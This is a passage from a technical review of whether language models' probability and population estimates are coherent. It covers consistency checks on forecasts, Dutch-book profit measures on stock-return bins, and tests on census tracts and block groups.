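| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
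| All checks | – | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The failure rates for Consequence and And are low partly because both are inequalities, which allow a range of answers, while an equation allows only one.

AndOr and But are the two sums from Zhu and Griffiths's study of basic probability rules. If a model's estimates are pulled towards 50%, the errors cancel out in AndOr and remain in But. GPT-4o-mini fits that pattern, failing AndOr on 38% of the news tuples and But on 75%, although the metrics do not show the direction of the error.

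Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 tuples about events up to 2028 for testing later models. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning had failure rates on these tuples that ranged from 7% on the Consequence check to 66% on the Cond check.

Newer models can still be very inconsistent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, web search and asked it each question separately. The root-mean-square residual was about 22 points for an event and its negation, and about 47 points for sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must occur. Invalid questions are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers checked 150 sets by hand and found no errors. Separate searches may explain part of it, since each search can turn up different evidence.

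*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models tested already dealt reliably with outcomes that exclude or contain one another. Yuan and colleagues found less favourable results for the same kinds of relation, so good results on one set of questions do not guarantee coherence on another.

### Ranking forecasters before the outcomes are known

The correlations support using consistency to compare forecasters on questions that have not yet resolved. Over all ten checks, the correlation with the Brier score was 0.62 for the website questions and 0.49 for the news questions. With the frequentist metric, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. Andrews and Sarkar later found a similar relationship for stock forecasts. Their ranking of models by guaranteed betting profit, which they calculate differently, correlated at 0.91 with the ranking by Brier score.

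More capable models may simply be better at both forecasting and staying consistent. To see how much general ability could explain the result, Paleka and colleagues correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency predicted forecasting accuracy better than MMLU did, though its advantage was modest with the arbitrage metric.

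The correlation estimates are also imprecise. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger. That left at most 14 forecasters, several of them based on the same model. Even with 14 independent forecasters, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.49 would run from about −0.05 to 0.81. The interval for the 0.92 on Cond would run from 0.76 to 0.98, although Cond stands out partly because it is the best of many results.

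Some checks were much more informative than others. One likely reason is that a forecaster can pass many of them by answering 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues point out that this satisfies Negation, Paraphrase, ExpEvidence, Consequence, And, Or and AndOr, and fails only But, Cond and CondCond. It fails Cond because the probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of both, and 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. Cond and CondCond also tracked accuracy best overall.

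A correlation between consistency and accuracy across forecasters does not show that making one forecaster more consistent will make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate. Yuan and colleagues had a language model with no special training reconcile GPT-5.1's linked forecasts. This removed every violation they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse.

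Training for accuracy does not improve every check either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 questions drawn from the news. The training rewarded correct answers and well-calibrated confidence, but not consistency. They then used the tuples about events up to 2028 to compare the model before and after training.

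The average violation fell by 15% on the arbitrage metric and by 4% on the frequentist metric. The paper's main text reports larger improvements, 44% and 19%, which do not match its detailed results. The arbitrage violation fell by 75% for And and 67% for Consequence, but rose by 46% for Negation, the simplest rule.

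## Stock-return forecasts scored by guaranteed betting profit

Paleka and colleagues checked each rule of probability with its own set of questions. Andrews and Sarkar (September 2026) instead ask about every event in one small forecasting problem. They then check all the rules at once with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints.

Each problem concerns a share's return on a single trading day, normally the next one. The prompt casts the model as a probabilistic forecaster, states the date and lists the share's returns on the previous 60 trading days. Andrews and Sarkar divide each return by the standard deviation of those 60, so a value of 1 means a rise of one standard deviation for volatile and stable shares alike. The basic prompt does not name the company, which makes it harder for a model to recall what the share did next. The model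 replies with a probability to four decimal places.

### From four bins to 14 events

Andrews and Sarkar sort the possible returns into four bins, exactly one of which will contain the actual return. B0 covers returns below −1, B3 covers returns of 1 or more, and B1 and B2 divide the range in between. These bins are the atoms, the most specific outcomes that the questions distinguish.

An event is a group of bins. Four bins form 2⁴ = 16 groups, but the empty group always has a probability of 0% and the group of all four always has 100%. The other 14 are the four single bins, the six groups of two and the four groups of three. They form seven pairs, each made up of an event and its complement.

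An incidence matrix shows which bins belong to which event. The full matrix has 14 rows, of which these are five:

| Event | B0 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B1 or B2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Not B0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An event's probability is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the probability of its bin. If the bins have probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, "B1 or B2" has a probability of 80% and "not B0" has a probability of 90%. A set of 14 answers is coherent if some set of four bin probabilities, adding up to 100%, produces all of them. Three bin probabilities determine the fourth, so all 14 coherent answers depend on only three numbers. A model that answers the 14 questions separately can therefore contradict itself in many ways.

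### Finding the best bets

As in de Finetti's argument, a bettor can buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, at the price the model states. The bettor may trade fractions of a ticket, but the total number bought and sold cannot exceed one. Let b₁ be the number of tickets the bettor buys on the first event (negative if the bettor sells), p₁ the model's probability for it, and M₁ⱼ the matrix entry for that event and bin j. If the return falls in bin j, the bettor's profit is:

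b₁ × (M₁ⱼ − p₁) + b₂ × (M₂ⱼ − p₂) + … + b₁₄ × (M₁₄ⱼ − p₁₄)

Each of the four bins has one such profit. The linear program finds the bets that maximize the smallest of these profits. If that smallest profit is above zero, the bets form a Dutch book.

In an example from the study, the forecasts are 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two adjacent bins and 0.8167 for their union, the event that the return falls in either bin. The two bin forecasts add up to only 0.7833, so a ticket on the union is overpriced relative to tickets on the two bins. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each bin and sells a third of a ticket on the union.

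| Bet | If the first bin | If the second bin | If neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first bin at 0.4000 | +0.2000 | −0.1333 | −0.1333 |
| Buy the second bin at 0.3833 | −0.1278 | +0.2056 | −0.1278 |
| Sell the union at 0.8167 | −0.0611 | −0.0611 | +0.2722 |
| Total | +0.0111 | +0.0111 | +0.0111 |

The profit is 0.0111, or about 1.1 cents, in every case. It is a third of the 0.0334 residual because the bettor must split one ticket among three events.

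A counting error may explain these three forecasts. The prompt lists 60 past returns, and the forecasts equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60 to four decimal places. The model may have counted how many past returns fell in each range and given those shares as its forecasts. If so, at least one count was wrong, because 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49.

The limit on tickets keeps the profit from growing without bound. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets no limit, so it uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) had already proposed the version with a limit as a way to evaluate language models and possibly train them. He also recommends giving the model one fixed role for all the linked questions, since it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

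### The profit equals the largest necessary correction

The guaranteed profit also measures how far the model's answers must move to become coherent. It equals the largest change to any single answer when the answers are adjusted to keep that change as small as possible. In the example, raising the two bins by 0.0111 each and lowering the union by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which are coherent apart from rounding. The largest change cannot be smaller, because the three changes together must close a gap of 0.0334.

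One half of the proof shows that the profit cannot exceed the correction. Any coherent set of forecasts has some largest difference δ from the model's answers. If those forecasts are the prices, any set of bets breaks even on average under the bin probabilities behind them, so it cannot make money in every bin. Trading at the model's prices improves the bettor's position by at most δ per ticket, and the bettor trades at most one ticket, so the guaranteed profit is at most δ.

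The other half shows that the bettor can earn the full amount. If an opponent chooses the bin probabilities and announces them before the bettor acts, the bettor's best reply is to put the whole ticket on the event where the model's answer differs most from the opponent's probabilities. This earns that difference on average, so the opponent chooses probabilities that make the largest difference as small as possible. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves does not matter, because the payoff is linear in each side's choice and both choose from closed, bounded, convex sets. The bettor can therefore move first and still secure the same profit, whatever the return turns out to be.

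This equivalence is older than language models. Dragonevskiy (2026) gives a similar short proof in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* and traces the idea of measuring incoherence by a capped sure loss to 2002 work by Schervish and others.

Like a residual, the guaranteed profit sets a minimum on the model's error. The true probabilities are coherent, so at least one answer must be off by at least that profit, which is 1.11 percentage points in the example.

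Under Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric, forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its complement yield over five times as much profit as forecasts of 50% and 60%. Under Andrews and Sarkar's measure, both pairs score 0.05, because each forecast has to move by 5 points for the pair to sum to 100%. The profits from the two studies are therefore on different scales.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, limits the stake on each event separately, which prevents the bettor from putting everything on the worst contradiction. The guaranteed profit then equals the smallest average correction that makes the answers consistent. Suppose that 13 of the 14 answers fit a 25% chance for each bin, but the answer for B0 is 31%. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.03, because the answers for B0 and its complement add up to 106% and each must fall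 by 3 points. With equal weights on the 14 events, Kato's measure gives 0.004.

### Comparing 15 models

The main comparison covers 100 stock-days, each a single stock on a single date. Andrews and Sarkar asked about 14 events for each stock-day, or 1,400 questions in total, and put each question to the models in a separate query. The 15 models included small open ones, such as Mistral Small 3.2, as well as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

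The average profit for the least coherent model was roughly a hundred times that for the most coherent. Their Brier scores differed far less, partly because the profit would be zero for a perfectly coherent model, whereas nobody can get a Brier score near zero on daily stock returns. Even a forecaster who knows that an event has a 40% probability gets an average Brier score of 0.24 on it.

The two rankings still agreed closely, with the rank correlation of 0.91 reported earlier. If the 15 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.74 to 0.97. The real uncertainty is larger because five of the models are versions of Claude and three are versions of GPT-5.6.

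The contradictions themselves probably explain little of this correlation. In the example with three forecasts, projection would improve the Brier score by only 0.00012, a tiny fraction of the 0.24 above. More likely, some models handle the list of past returns better than others, which would make their forecasts more coherent and more accurate.

A low profit does not guarantee accuracy, because a model that ignored the returns and gave every bin 25% would have a profit of zero on every stock-day.

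The calibrated but incoherent forecaster described earlier was calibrated only over all six statements together, but Kato describes one that is calibrated on each question separately. Asked about an event that happens half the time, this forecaster answers 0% or 100% and is always right. Asked about the event's complement, the forecaster always answers 50%, which is calibrated because the complement also happens half the time. Yet the two answers always add up to either 50% or 150%, so a bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.25 each time. Kato proves that calibration on each separate question requires the answers to be coherent only on average over many cases.

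### More shares and more days

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B for their experiments with different questions and prompts, sending it 345,500 requests in total. In one group of experiments, they asked about combinations of outcomes, such as one share's return falling in bin B0 while another's falls in B2, or the same share's return falling in particular bins on two different days.

Two shares with four bins each have 4 × 4 = 16 atoms, as does one share over two days. Each further day multiplies the number by four, so ten days would produce more than a million. The linear program is therefore manageable only for small problems. Dragonevskiy notes that checking every constraint among logically linked statements is NP-complete in general, but checking groups of a fixed size is practical.

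GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when the questions covered more shares or more days. This result is hard to interpret by itself because adding events to a set can never lower the guaranteed profit. The bettor can ignore the new events and make the same bets, so a set of 30 events will tend to yield a higher profit than a set of 14 even if the model answers both equally well.

Andrews and Sarkar therefore ran a matched test with eight events in every set. For two shares, called A and B, each set contained the four single bins for A and four combinations:

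| Linked set | Dispersed set |
|---|---|
| A in B0 and B in B0 | A in B0 and B in B1 |
| A in B0 and B in B1 | A in B1 and B in B2 |
| A in B0 and B in B2 | A in B2 and B in B3 |
| A in B0 and B in B3 | A in B3 and B in B0 |

The four combinations in the linked set cover every way A's return can fall in B0, so their probabilities must add up to the probability of that bin. The dispersed set does not impose this equation, but it still imposes inequalities. For example, A's return falling in B0 while B's falls in B1 cannot be more likely than A's return falling in B0.

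The linked sets had a higher average profit, by 0.00097 (about 0.1 percentage points) for two shares and by 0.0021 (about 0.2 percentage points) in a similar test with two days. Both differences are small but statistically clear, and the number of events cannot explain them. They show that the model's answers contained contradictions that a bettor could exploit only once the set included all the parts of a total. They do not mean that the model reasoned worse about linked events, because it answered each question separately, without information about which set the answer would go into.

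Average profits varied little with the forecast horizon. They were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 for a trading day two, five and ten years ahead, with overlapping confidence intervals. Because a company can disappear in ten years, the prompts included an instruction to assume that the share would still be trading. Without it, the model could have assigned some probability to an outcome outside the four bins.

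### Irrelevant notes

In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar inserted a short note from the person requesting the forecast between the list of returns and the question. They tried seven notes:

- a gut feeling that the probability is around 70%, from someone who admits to knowing little about forecasting
- optimism about the share
- fear of what the share might do next
- a phone battery at 70%
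- coffee that morning
- an investment of about 10% of the person's savings in the company
- a love of gambling and big risks

All but the last increased incoherence by a statistically significant amount. The gut feeling and the optimism had the largest effects, and irrelevant details could raise the average profit about tenfold.

A forecaster might reasonably take some notes into account, because an investor could have good reasons for optimism. But every question in a set came with the same note, so the answers should still have been consistent with each other. If optimism made high returns seem more likely, the probabilities of the upper bins should have risen by as much in total as those of the lower bins fell. If it instead raised the probability of whatever event the question named, the probabilities of an event and its complement would both rise, and a bettor could profit.

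The 70% in two of the notes could make answers inconsistent in a similar way. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event 40% and its complement 60%, and the note pulls each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 43% and 61%, which add up to 104% and guarantee a profit of 0.02. Unlike the pull towards 50% that Zhu and Griffiths described, a pull towards 70% does not cancel out between an event and its complement.

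Anchoring is the influence of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Models have little reason to be confident about daily stock returns, so anchors may influence these forecasts more than answers to factual questions.

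Irrelevant details also affect other systems and tasks. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), changing the sum of two dice given before a description of a shoplifting case changed the average sentence implied by Jev's answers. Zheng, in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, finds that context irrelevant to payoffs makes AI financial advice unstable. Andrews and Sarkar's experiment shows that such shifts in a model's answers can also leave its own probabilities in conflict with each other.

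Giving the model more information reduced incoherence in some cases. Andrews and Sarkar tried adding a count of past returns in each bin, instructions to make that count and start from the resulting shares, the company's name, or the name with a news headline from before the market closed. A model that reported the past shares correctly would be perfectly coherent, so the basic test may partly measure how well a model counts.

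### Repeating and grouping the questions

Averaging a model's answers to each question across runs, then computing the profit, never gives a higher profit than computing it for each run and averaging the results. If a model gives an event and its complement 52% each in one run and 48% each in another, each run has a profit of 0.02, but the averaged answers are 50% each, which is coherent and allows no guaranteed profit. Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five runs and found only a modest improvement.

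GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so on average fewer than one answer in a set of 14 varied. The noise floor is therefore low for this model, and most of its incoherence comes from answers that conflict in every run. If miscounting is the cause, the model must often repeat the same miscount.

Grouping the questions had a stronger effect, but it depended on which questions were grouped. The average profit fell when a prompt asked about an event and its complement together, but rose when it asked about two events that give little information about each other, such as "B0 or B1" and "B1 or B2". So asking several questions at once does not by itself make answers more coherent. Only the prompt with all 14 events nearly eliminated the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would cause.

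Andrews and Sarkar did not repeat these prompt experiments on the other 14 models, and they caution that a different prompt might change the models' ranking. For example, a model that varies more between runs might gain more from averaging.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply outside finance. Dragonevskiy used the same cap on bets to test open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual statements, taking the probability of an affirmative answer as the price. When all the questions had the same format, the answers were close to coherent. But bets that combined different formats, or a statement and its negation, guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked. The worst results came from a 7-billion-parameter model, on facts for which its answers were uncertain.

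## Population totals: census areas and their parts

The stock-return study could show that a model's probabilities conflicted, but not which were wrong, because nobody knows the true probability of tomorrow's return. The US Census Bureau publishes populations for tracts and for the block groups inside them, so Shah and colleagues could test whether a model's answers added up and also compare each answer with the published figure.

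Their measure of inconsistency, the coherence error, is the residual as a share of the model's own answer for the tract:

coherence error = |sum of block-group answers − tract answer| / tract answer

This measure is 24% for Grok 4.7's answers about Tract 6609, as calculated earlier. A signed version leaves out the absolute value, so it is positive when the block group populations add up to more than the tract population.

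### Thirty tracts in Cook County

Cook County, which contains Chicago, has 1,332 tracts and 4,002 block groups. The first study used 30 tracts, six from each fifth of the income range, and their 89 block groups. Each prompt gave the type of area, its census code, a short description, the coordinates of a point inside it and its land area. The prompt asked for the population and median household income, and told the model to estimate rather than refuse.

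Shah and colleagues tested nine settings, each pairing one model with one level of reasoning effort. They asked every question two or three times and averaged the answers. The table gives medians over the tracts. The last column compares the tract answers with the Census Bureau's survey estimates.

| Setting | Coherence error | Noise alone | Tract error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 12.0% | 4.9% | 15.0% |
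| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium effort | 12.6% | 4.7% | 19.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | 13.4% | 4.4% | 14.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 16.2% | 5.0% | 19.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna, low effort | 17.2% | 6.7% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 15.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.4% | 7.7% | 25.4% |
| Grok 4.7, low effort | 12.6% | 5.2% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 18.4% | 3.4% | 23.1% |

The "noise alone" column comes from the simulation described earlier. The result depends on how one represents the variation between runs, so Shah and colleagues tried three versions:

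- Redraw each area's own deviations from its average. The average comes from the same few answers, which makes these deviations slightly too small, so the simulation enlarges them, by 22% when there are three runs.
- Draw the noise from a bell curve with the area's own variance.
- Use one variance for all tracts and another for all block groups.

For the two main settings, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 at low effort, the three versions of the simulation gave typical coherence errors between 4.8% and 6.4%. The observed errors were 12.0% and 12.6%, and none of the 1,000 simulations in any version reached them.

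This result depends on averaging the runs. In single runs, the coherence error averaged 14.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 16.6% for Grok. Noise alone would typically produce an error of 8% to 11%, and up to 3.6% of the simulations matched or exceeded GPT's figure. Averaging three runs roughly halved the simulated noise but reduced the observed errors much less, as expected if the underlying estimates were inconsistent.

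With more reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers varied less between runs, but its coherence error did not fall. Two runs of the same tract question differed by a median of 12.0% at low effort, 10.0% at medium effort and 8.5% at high effort, while the coherence error was 12.0%, 12.6% and 13.4%. With only 30 tracts, the confidence interval for the coherence error at low effort runs from 5.6% to 21.6%, so the slight rise is not meaningful, and a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

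The models estimated these populations rather than recalling them. Memorised census figures for the parts would add up to the figure for the whole, but none of the main models' averaged tract answers matched any of four published figures for the tract. The models can recall some census figures, though. In the second study, all three returned Cook County's exact 2020 population every time.

### Why sensible guesses do not add up

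When an area's population is uncertain, it helps to lean towards a typical size. If a tract's land area and neighbourhood suggest 7,000 people, that estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because few tracts are that large. The Census Bureau's *Geographic Terms and Concepts* says tracts generally have between 1,200 and 8,000 people, with an optimum of 4,000. For block groups, *Census Block Groups Geographic Area Descriptions* gives a range of 600 to 3,000 and an optimum of 1,500.

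Suppose an estimator always answers halfway between the size the clues suggest and the optimum size. For simplicity, suppose also that the clues are exactly right.

| Tract | Tract estimate | Estimate per block group | Sum of block groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 block groups of 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,750 | 3,500 | −500 (−13%) |
| 3 block groups of 1,400 | 4,100 | 1,450 | 4,350 | +250 (+6%) |
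| 5 block groups of 900 | 4,250 | 1,200 | 6,000 | +1,750 (+41%) |

The true populations cancel out of the gap, which is half the difference between 1,500 times the number of block groups and 4,000. Typical size contributes 750 people to each block group's estimate, so it adds 3,750 to the sum for a tract of five. It contributes only 2,000 to the tract estimate, however many block groups the tract has. An estimator who relied more heavily on typical sizes would have larger gaps.

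Statisticians call this tendency shrinkage, and the models' answers show it clearly. Where one block group had ten times the population of another, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers typically differed by a factor of four and Grok's by a factor of 2.2. Shah and colleagues then replaced each block-group answer with the value predicted by this trend alone and kept the tract answers. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the predicted and observed excesses were both 20% in tracts with four block groups. In tracts with five, the predicted excess was 35% and the observed excess was 33%, but the sample had only two such tracts. The match was less close for small tracts. In tracts with two block groups, Grok's block-group answers fell 13% short, compared with the predicted 1%.

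Shrinkage also appears when models estimate other sizes. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, asked nine models to judge quantities such as the ratio of two line lengths. In one experiment, Llama 4 Maverick's answers leaned towards the middle of the range, as people's answers do. In *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026), GPT-5.4 captured broad areas of high population density but smoothed out differences between neighbouring block groups. This is consistent with shrinkage, but it could also reflect a lack of local knowledge.

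The models did not shrink their answers too much. When two of GPT-6.1 Sol's block-group answers differed by 10%, the true populations differed by only about 6% on average. More shrinkage would therefore have made the answers for individual areas more accurate, but by the arithmetic above it would tend to widen the gap between the levels.

Ordinary regressions fail in the same way. Shah and colleagues fitted one regression for tracts and another for block groups, using data from the rest of Cook County, and used them to estimate the sampled areas one at a time. Given only the typical size for each level, the regressions had a coherence error of 27.3%. Adding land area reduced the error to 16.2%, and adding location as well reduced it to 12.3%, about the same as the best language models. The regressions with location also fell short by 15% in tracts with two block groups and overshot by 44%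 in those with five. So shrinkage on its own can produce contradictions as large as the language models'.

Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026) show in *Hierarchical forecasting* that the expected values of a total and its parts always add up if they are worked out from the same information, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Asking about each area in a separate prompt breaks this condition, even when the same model answers every question. The tract prompt gives the tract's land area but not the number of block groups, and a block-group prompt gives that block group's land area but nothing about its neighbours. A perfect reasoner with no memory of census figures could therefore give answers that don't add up, so a contradiction of this kind is only weak evidence of faulty reasoning.

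If the missing information causes the error, supplying it should help. In a further test, Shah and colleagues told three models how many block groups the tract had. The coherence error fell from 12.0% to 9.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 17.2% to 12.0% for GPT-6 Luna, but rose from 15.3% to 19.8% for GPT-5.4. These results only partly support the explanation, and the intervals around the figures are wide.

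### Three hundred tracts

The second study covered 300 tracts and 964 block groups. It included all 49 of the county's tracts with six or seven block groups, 60 of the 164 with one, and 191 with two to five. It tested three settings from the first study: GPT-5.4 with no reasoning, and GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, both at low effort. Each model estimated the population and the number of housing units in every area three times.

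Before asking any model, Shah and colleagues wrote down four predictions about coherence:

- The coherence error of the averaged answers would exceed the 97.5th percentile of the noise simulations.
- The sum of the block groups would rise, relative to the tract answer, with the number of block groups.
- Where a tract had only one block group, the models would give a lower figure for the block group than for the tract.
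- Answers from joint elicitation would add up.

All four held for every model and for both people and housing units. The median coherence error for population was 16.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 17.7% for GPT-6 Luna and 27.2% for GPT-5.4, with noise limits of 6.0%, 8.3% and 11.2% respectively. A representative sample would give lower medians, because tracts with one, six or seven block groups make up over a third of this sample but only 16% of the county's tracts. For tracts with two to five block groups, GPT-6.1 Sol's coherence error was 12.1%, almost the same as in the first study.

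The signed errors for population follow the pattern in the made-up example:

| Block groups in tract | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17% | −27% | −29% |
| 2 | −2% | −12% | −7% |
| 3 | +9% | +1% | +10% |
| 4 | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| 5 | +29% | +16% | +30% |
| 6 or 7 | +37% | +24% | +44% |

Random variation between runs would not make the error change direction as the number of block groups grows. All three models come from OpenAI, but Grok and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the same change in the smaller study.

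The published 2020 populations of small areas are not exact counts. The Census Bureau adds random noise to its measurements to protect privacy, then adjusts the results until all the levels agree, as *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains. These changes could slightly distort the measured accuracy of the population answers, but they cannot cause a coherence error, which depends only on the model's answers. The Bureau does not change the number of housing units in each block, and the results for housing units were much the same as those for population.

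### One area under two names

A tract with a single block group covers the same ground as that block group. The prompts for the tract and the block group gave the same coordinates and land area, and differed only in the type of area, the code and the description. Yet the models' answers were 17% to 29% lower for the block group than for the tract.

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna gave tract answers close to the published count, but their block-group answers were too low. Their typical block-group answers were 1,228 and 1,220, while the true median for these areas was 1,526. The median for all block groups in the county is 1,218, so both models seem to have answered with the usual size of a block group there. GPT-5.4's block-group answers were about right, but its tract answers were typically 57% too high.

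Someone who did not know that the tract had only one block group would be right to guess a lower population for "block group" than for "tract". The comparison therefore shows how heavily the models rely on typical sizes when they don't remember the figure. If the models' answers were used to make maps, a map of tracts and a map of block groups would show different populations for the same streets.

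Such differences can also affect conclusions. In the first study, the two main models estimated median incomes for 29 tracts and for their block groups. Block-group medians cannot be summed to give a tract's median, so Shah and colleagues instead listed the ten poorest tracts twice, once from the tract answers and once from the average of the block-group answers in each tract. Each model's two lists differed by one tract, whereas the census data give the same list at both levels. Inaccuracy had a larger effect, as the list from each model's tract answers shared only seven of its ten tracts with the census list.

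### Adding up without being right

The simplest way to pass the test is to multiply every area's size by a single population density. Cook County has about 2,156 people per square kilometre, and Tract 6609 covers 1.811 square kilometres, which gives an estimate of 3,905 people. The block groups' land areas add up to the tract's, so their estimated populations do too, and the coherence error is zero for every tract in the county. But the census figure for Tract 6609 is 5,631, and the method's median error was 62% for tracts and 60% for block groups. The two main models had median tract errors of 15% and 17%.

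Among the nine language-model settings, those with less coherent answers also tended to have less accurate ones, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the coherence error and the tract error. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.4 to 0.96 if the settings were independent, but three of them use the same model. With the four regressions included, the correlation falls to 0.63. A low coherence error is therefore some evidence in favour of one language model over another, but it does not show that an arbitrary method is accurate.

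For some models, coherence error helped identify individual tracts with bad answers. Grok's coherence error exceeded 10% in 9 of the 10 tracts where its answer was more than 20% off, compared with 6 expected by chance. It also exceeded 10% in 9 of the other 20 tracts, so half the flagged tracts were false alarms. For GPT-5.4, the same threshold flagged 10 of 11 bad answers.

### Averaging the levels or adding up the parts

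Shah and colleagues compared two simple ways to reconcile a tract's population with those of its block groups. Averaging sets the tract's population to the mean of the direct answer for the tract and the sum of the block-group answers, then scales the block-group answers to match. The other method keeps the block-group answers and uses their sum as the tract's population.

For Tract 6609, averaging Grok's direct answer of 5,821 with its block-group sum of 4,446 gives 5,134. The block-group estimates rise by 15% to match, from 1,350, 1,254 and 1,842 to 1,559, 1,448 and 2,127. The figures now add up, apart from rounding, but the error in the tract total has grown from 3% to 9% because Grok's direct answer happened to be close to the true figure.

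Averaging generally helped. In the first study, it lowered the median tract error in all nine settings, by 2.9 to 6.2 percentage points, although the confidence interval excluded zero in only three. The change in block-group error ranged from −3.4 to +2.8 points.

The second study allowed a fuller comparison, using about 145 tracts that the researchers had held back. The table shows the factor by which a typical population answer was off, so 1.20 means the answer was 20% too high or about 17% too low.

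| Method | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracts** | | | |
| Direct answer, 3 runs | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Direct answer, 12 runs | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Joint elicitation | 1.19 | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| Averaging the levels | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Sum of the block groups | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Number of block groups only | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| **Block groups** | | | |
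| Direct answer | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Joint elicitation | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Scaled after averaging | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

For tracts, using the sum was about as accurate as averaging. It also left the block-group answers unchanged, while averaging made them significantly worse for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Some of the gain might come from asking more questions, since each sum draws on about ten answers. But asking the tract question 12 times and averaging the answers (the row for 12 runs) helped much less, because averaging reduces random variation but not an error that every run shares.

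The sum also uses the number of block groups in the tract, which the tract question leaves out. To measure the effect of this number alone, Shah and colleagues divided the model's answer for Cook County by 4,002 and multiplied by the number of block groups in the tract. This crude estimate was more accurate than the direct tract answers for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.4, but less accurate than the sum for all three models. Knowing the number of block groups therefore explains some of the improvement for those two models, and the block-group answers add local information.

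Nguyen and colleagues raise the same issue for economic forecasts. Studies usually credit the constraint for the improvement from reconciliation, but the separate forecasts typically draw on different data, and combining that data can improve them even if they already add up.

Statisticians who estimate figures for small areas have long known that shrunken estimates may not add up to the estimate for the larger area. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) describes the usual remedy, benchmarking, which can simply mean multiplying all the small-area figures by one factor so that they add up to the larger area's total. Benchmarking makes sense when a large survey sample makes that total reliable. In the second study, the models' direct answers for tracts were less accurate than the sums of their block-group answers, so scaling the block groups to match the direct answers would have made the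 totals less accurate.

The comparison of simple methods was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the four predictions. Shah and colleagues had also specified a more elaborate correction in advance, but it beat the best simple method in only one of 12 tests. Standard projection had a higher typical error than the sum at both levels, even though it cannot increase the total squared error of a set of answers.

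Sums of parts are not always better than direct answers. In Joy's tests of models that label texts, rebuilding the answers from their parts improved Laya's results and worsened Jev's.

### Asking about the tract and its parts together

In joint elicitation, a single prompt listed the tract and all its block groups without stating that the figures should add up. In the first study, the block-group figures summed to within 1% of the tract figure in every case for four models and in 99% of cases for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

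The models did this by choosing a total and dividing it. Depending on the model, 11% to 80% of answers divided the total in proportion to land area. Land area is a poor guide to how people are spread within a tract, and most models' block-group answers became less accurate. Median error rose from 29.7% to 38.2% for GPT-5.4, from 32.2% to 36.1% for Grok and from 31.3% to 38.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-6 Luna also got worse. GPT-6.1 Sol's error fell slightly, from 28.4% to 26.9%, but splitting its total evenly would have given 25.7%. No model's joint block-group answers were more accurate than an even split.

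The second study found a similar loss of accuracy for all three models, including GPT-6.1 Sol. The joint answers were less accurate about the sizes of the block groups, but they still ranked the block groups within each tract about as well as the separate answers did, contrary to another prediction in the plan.

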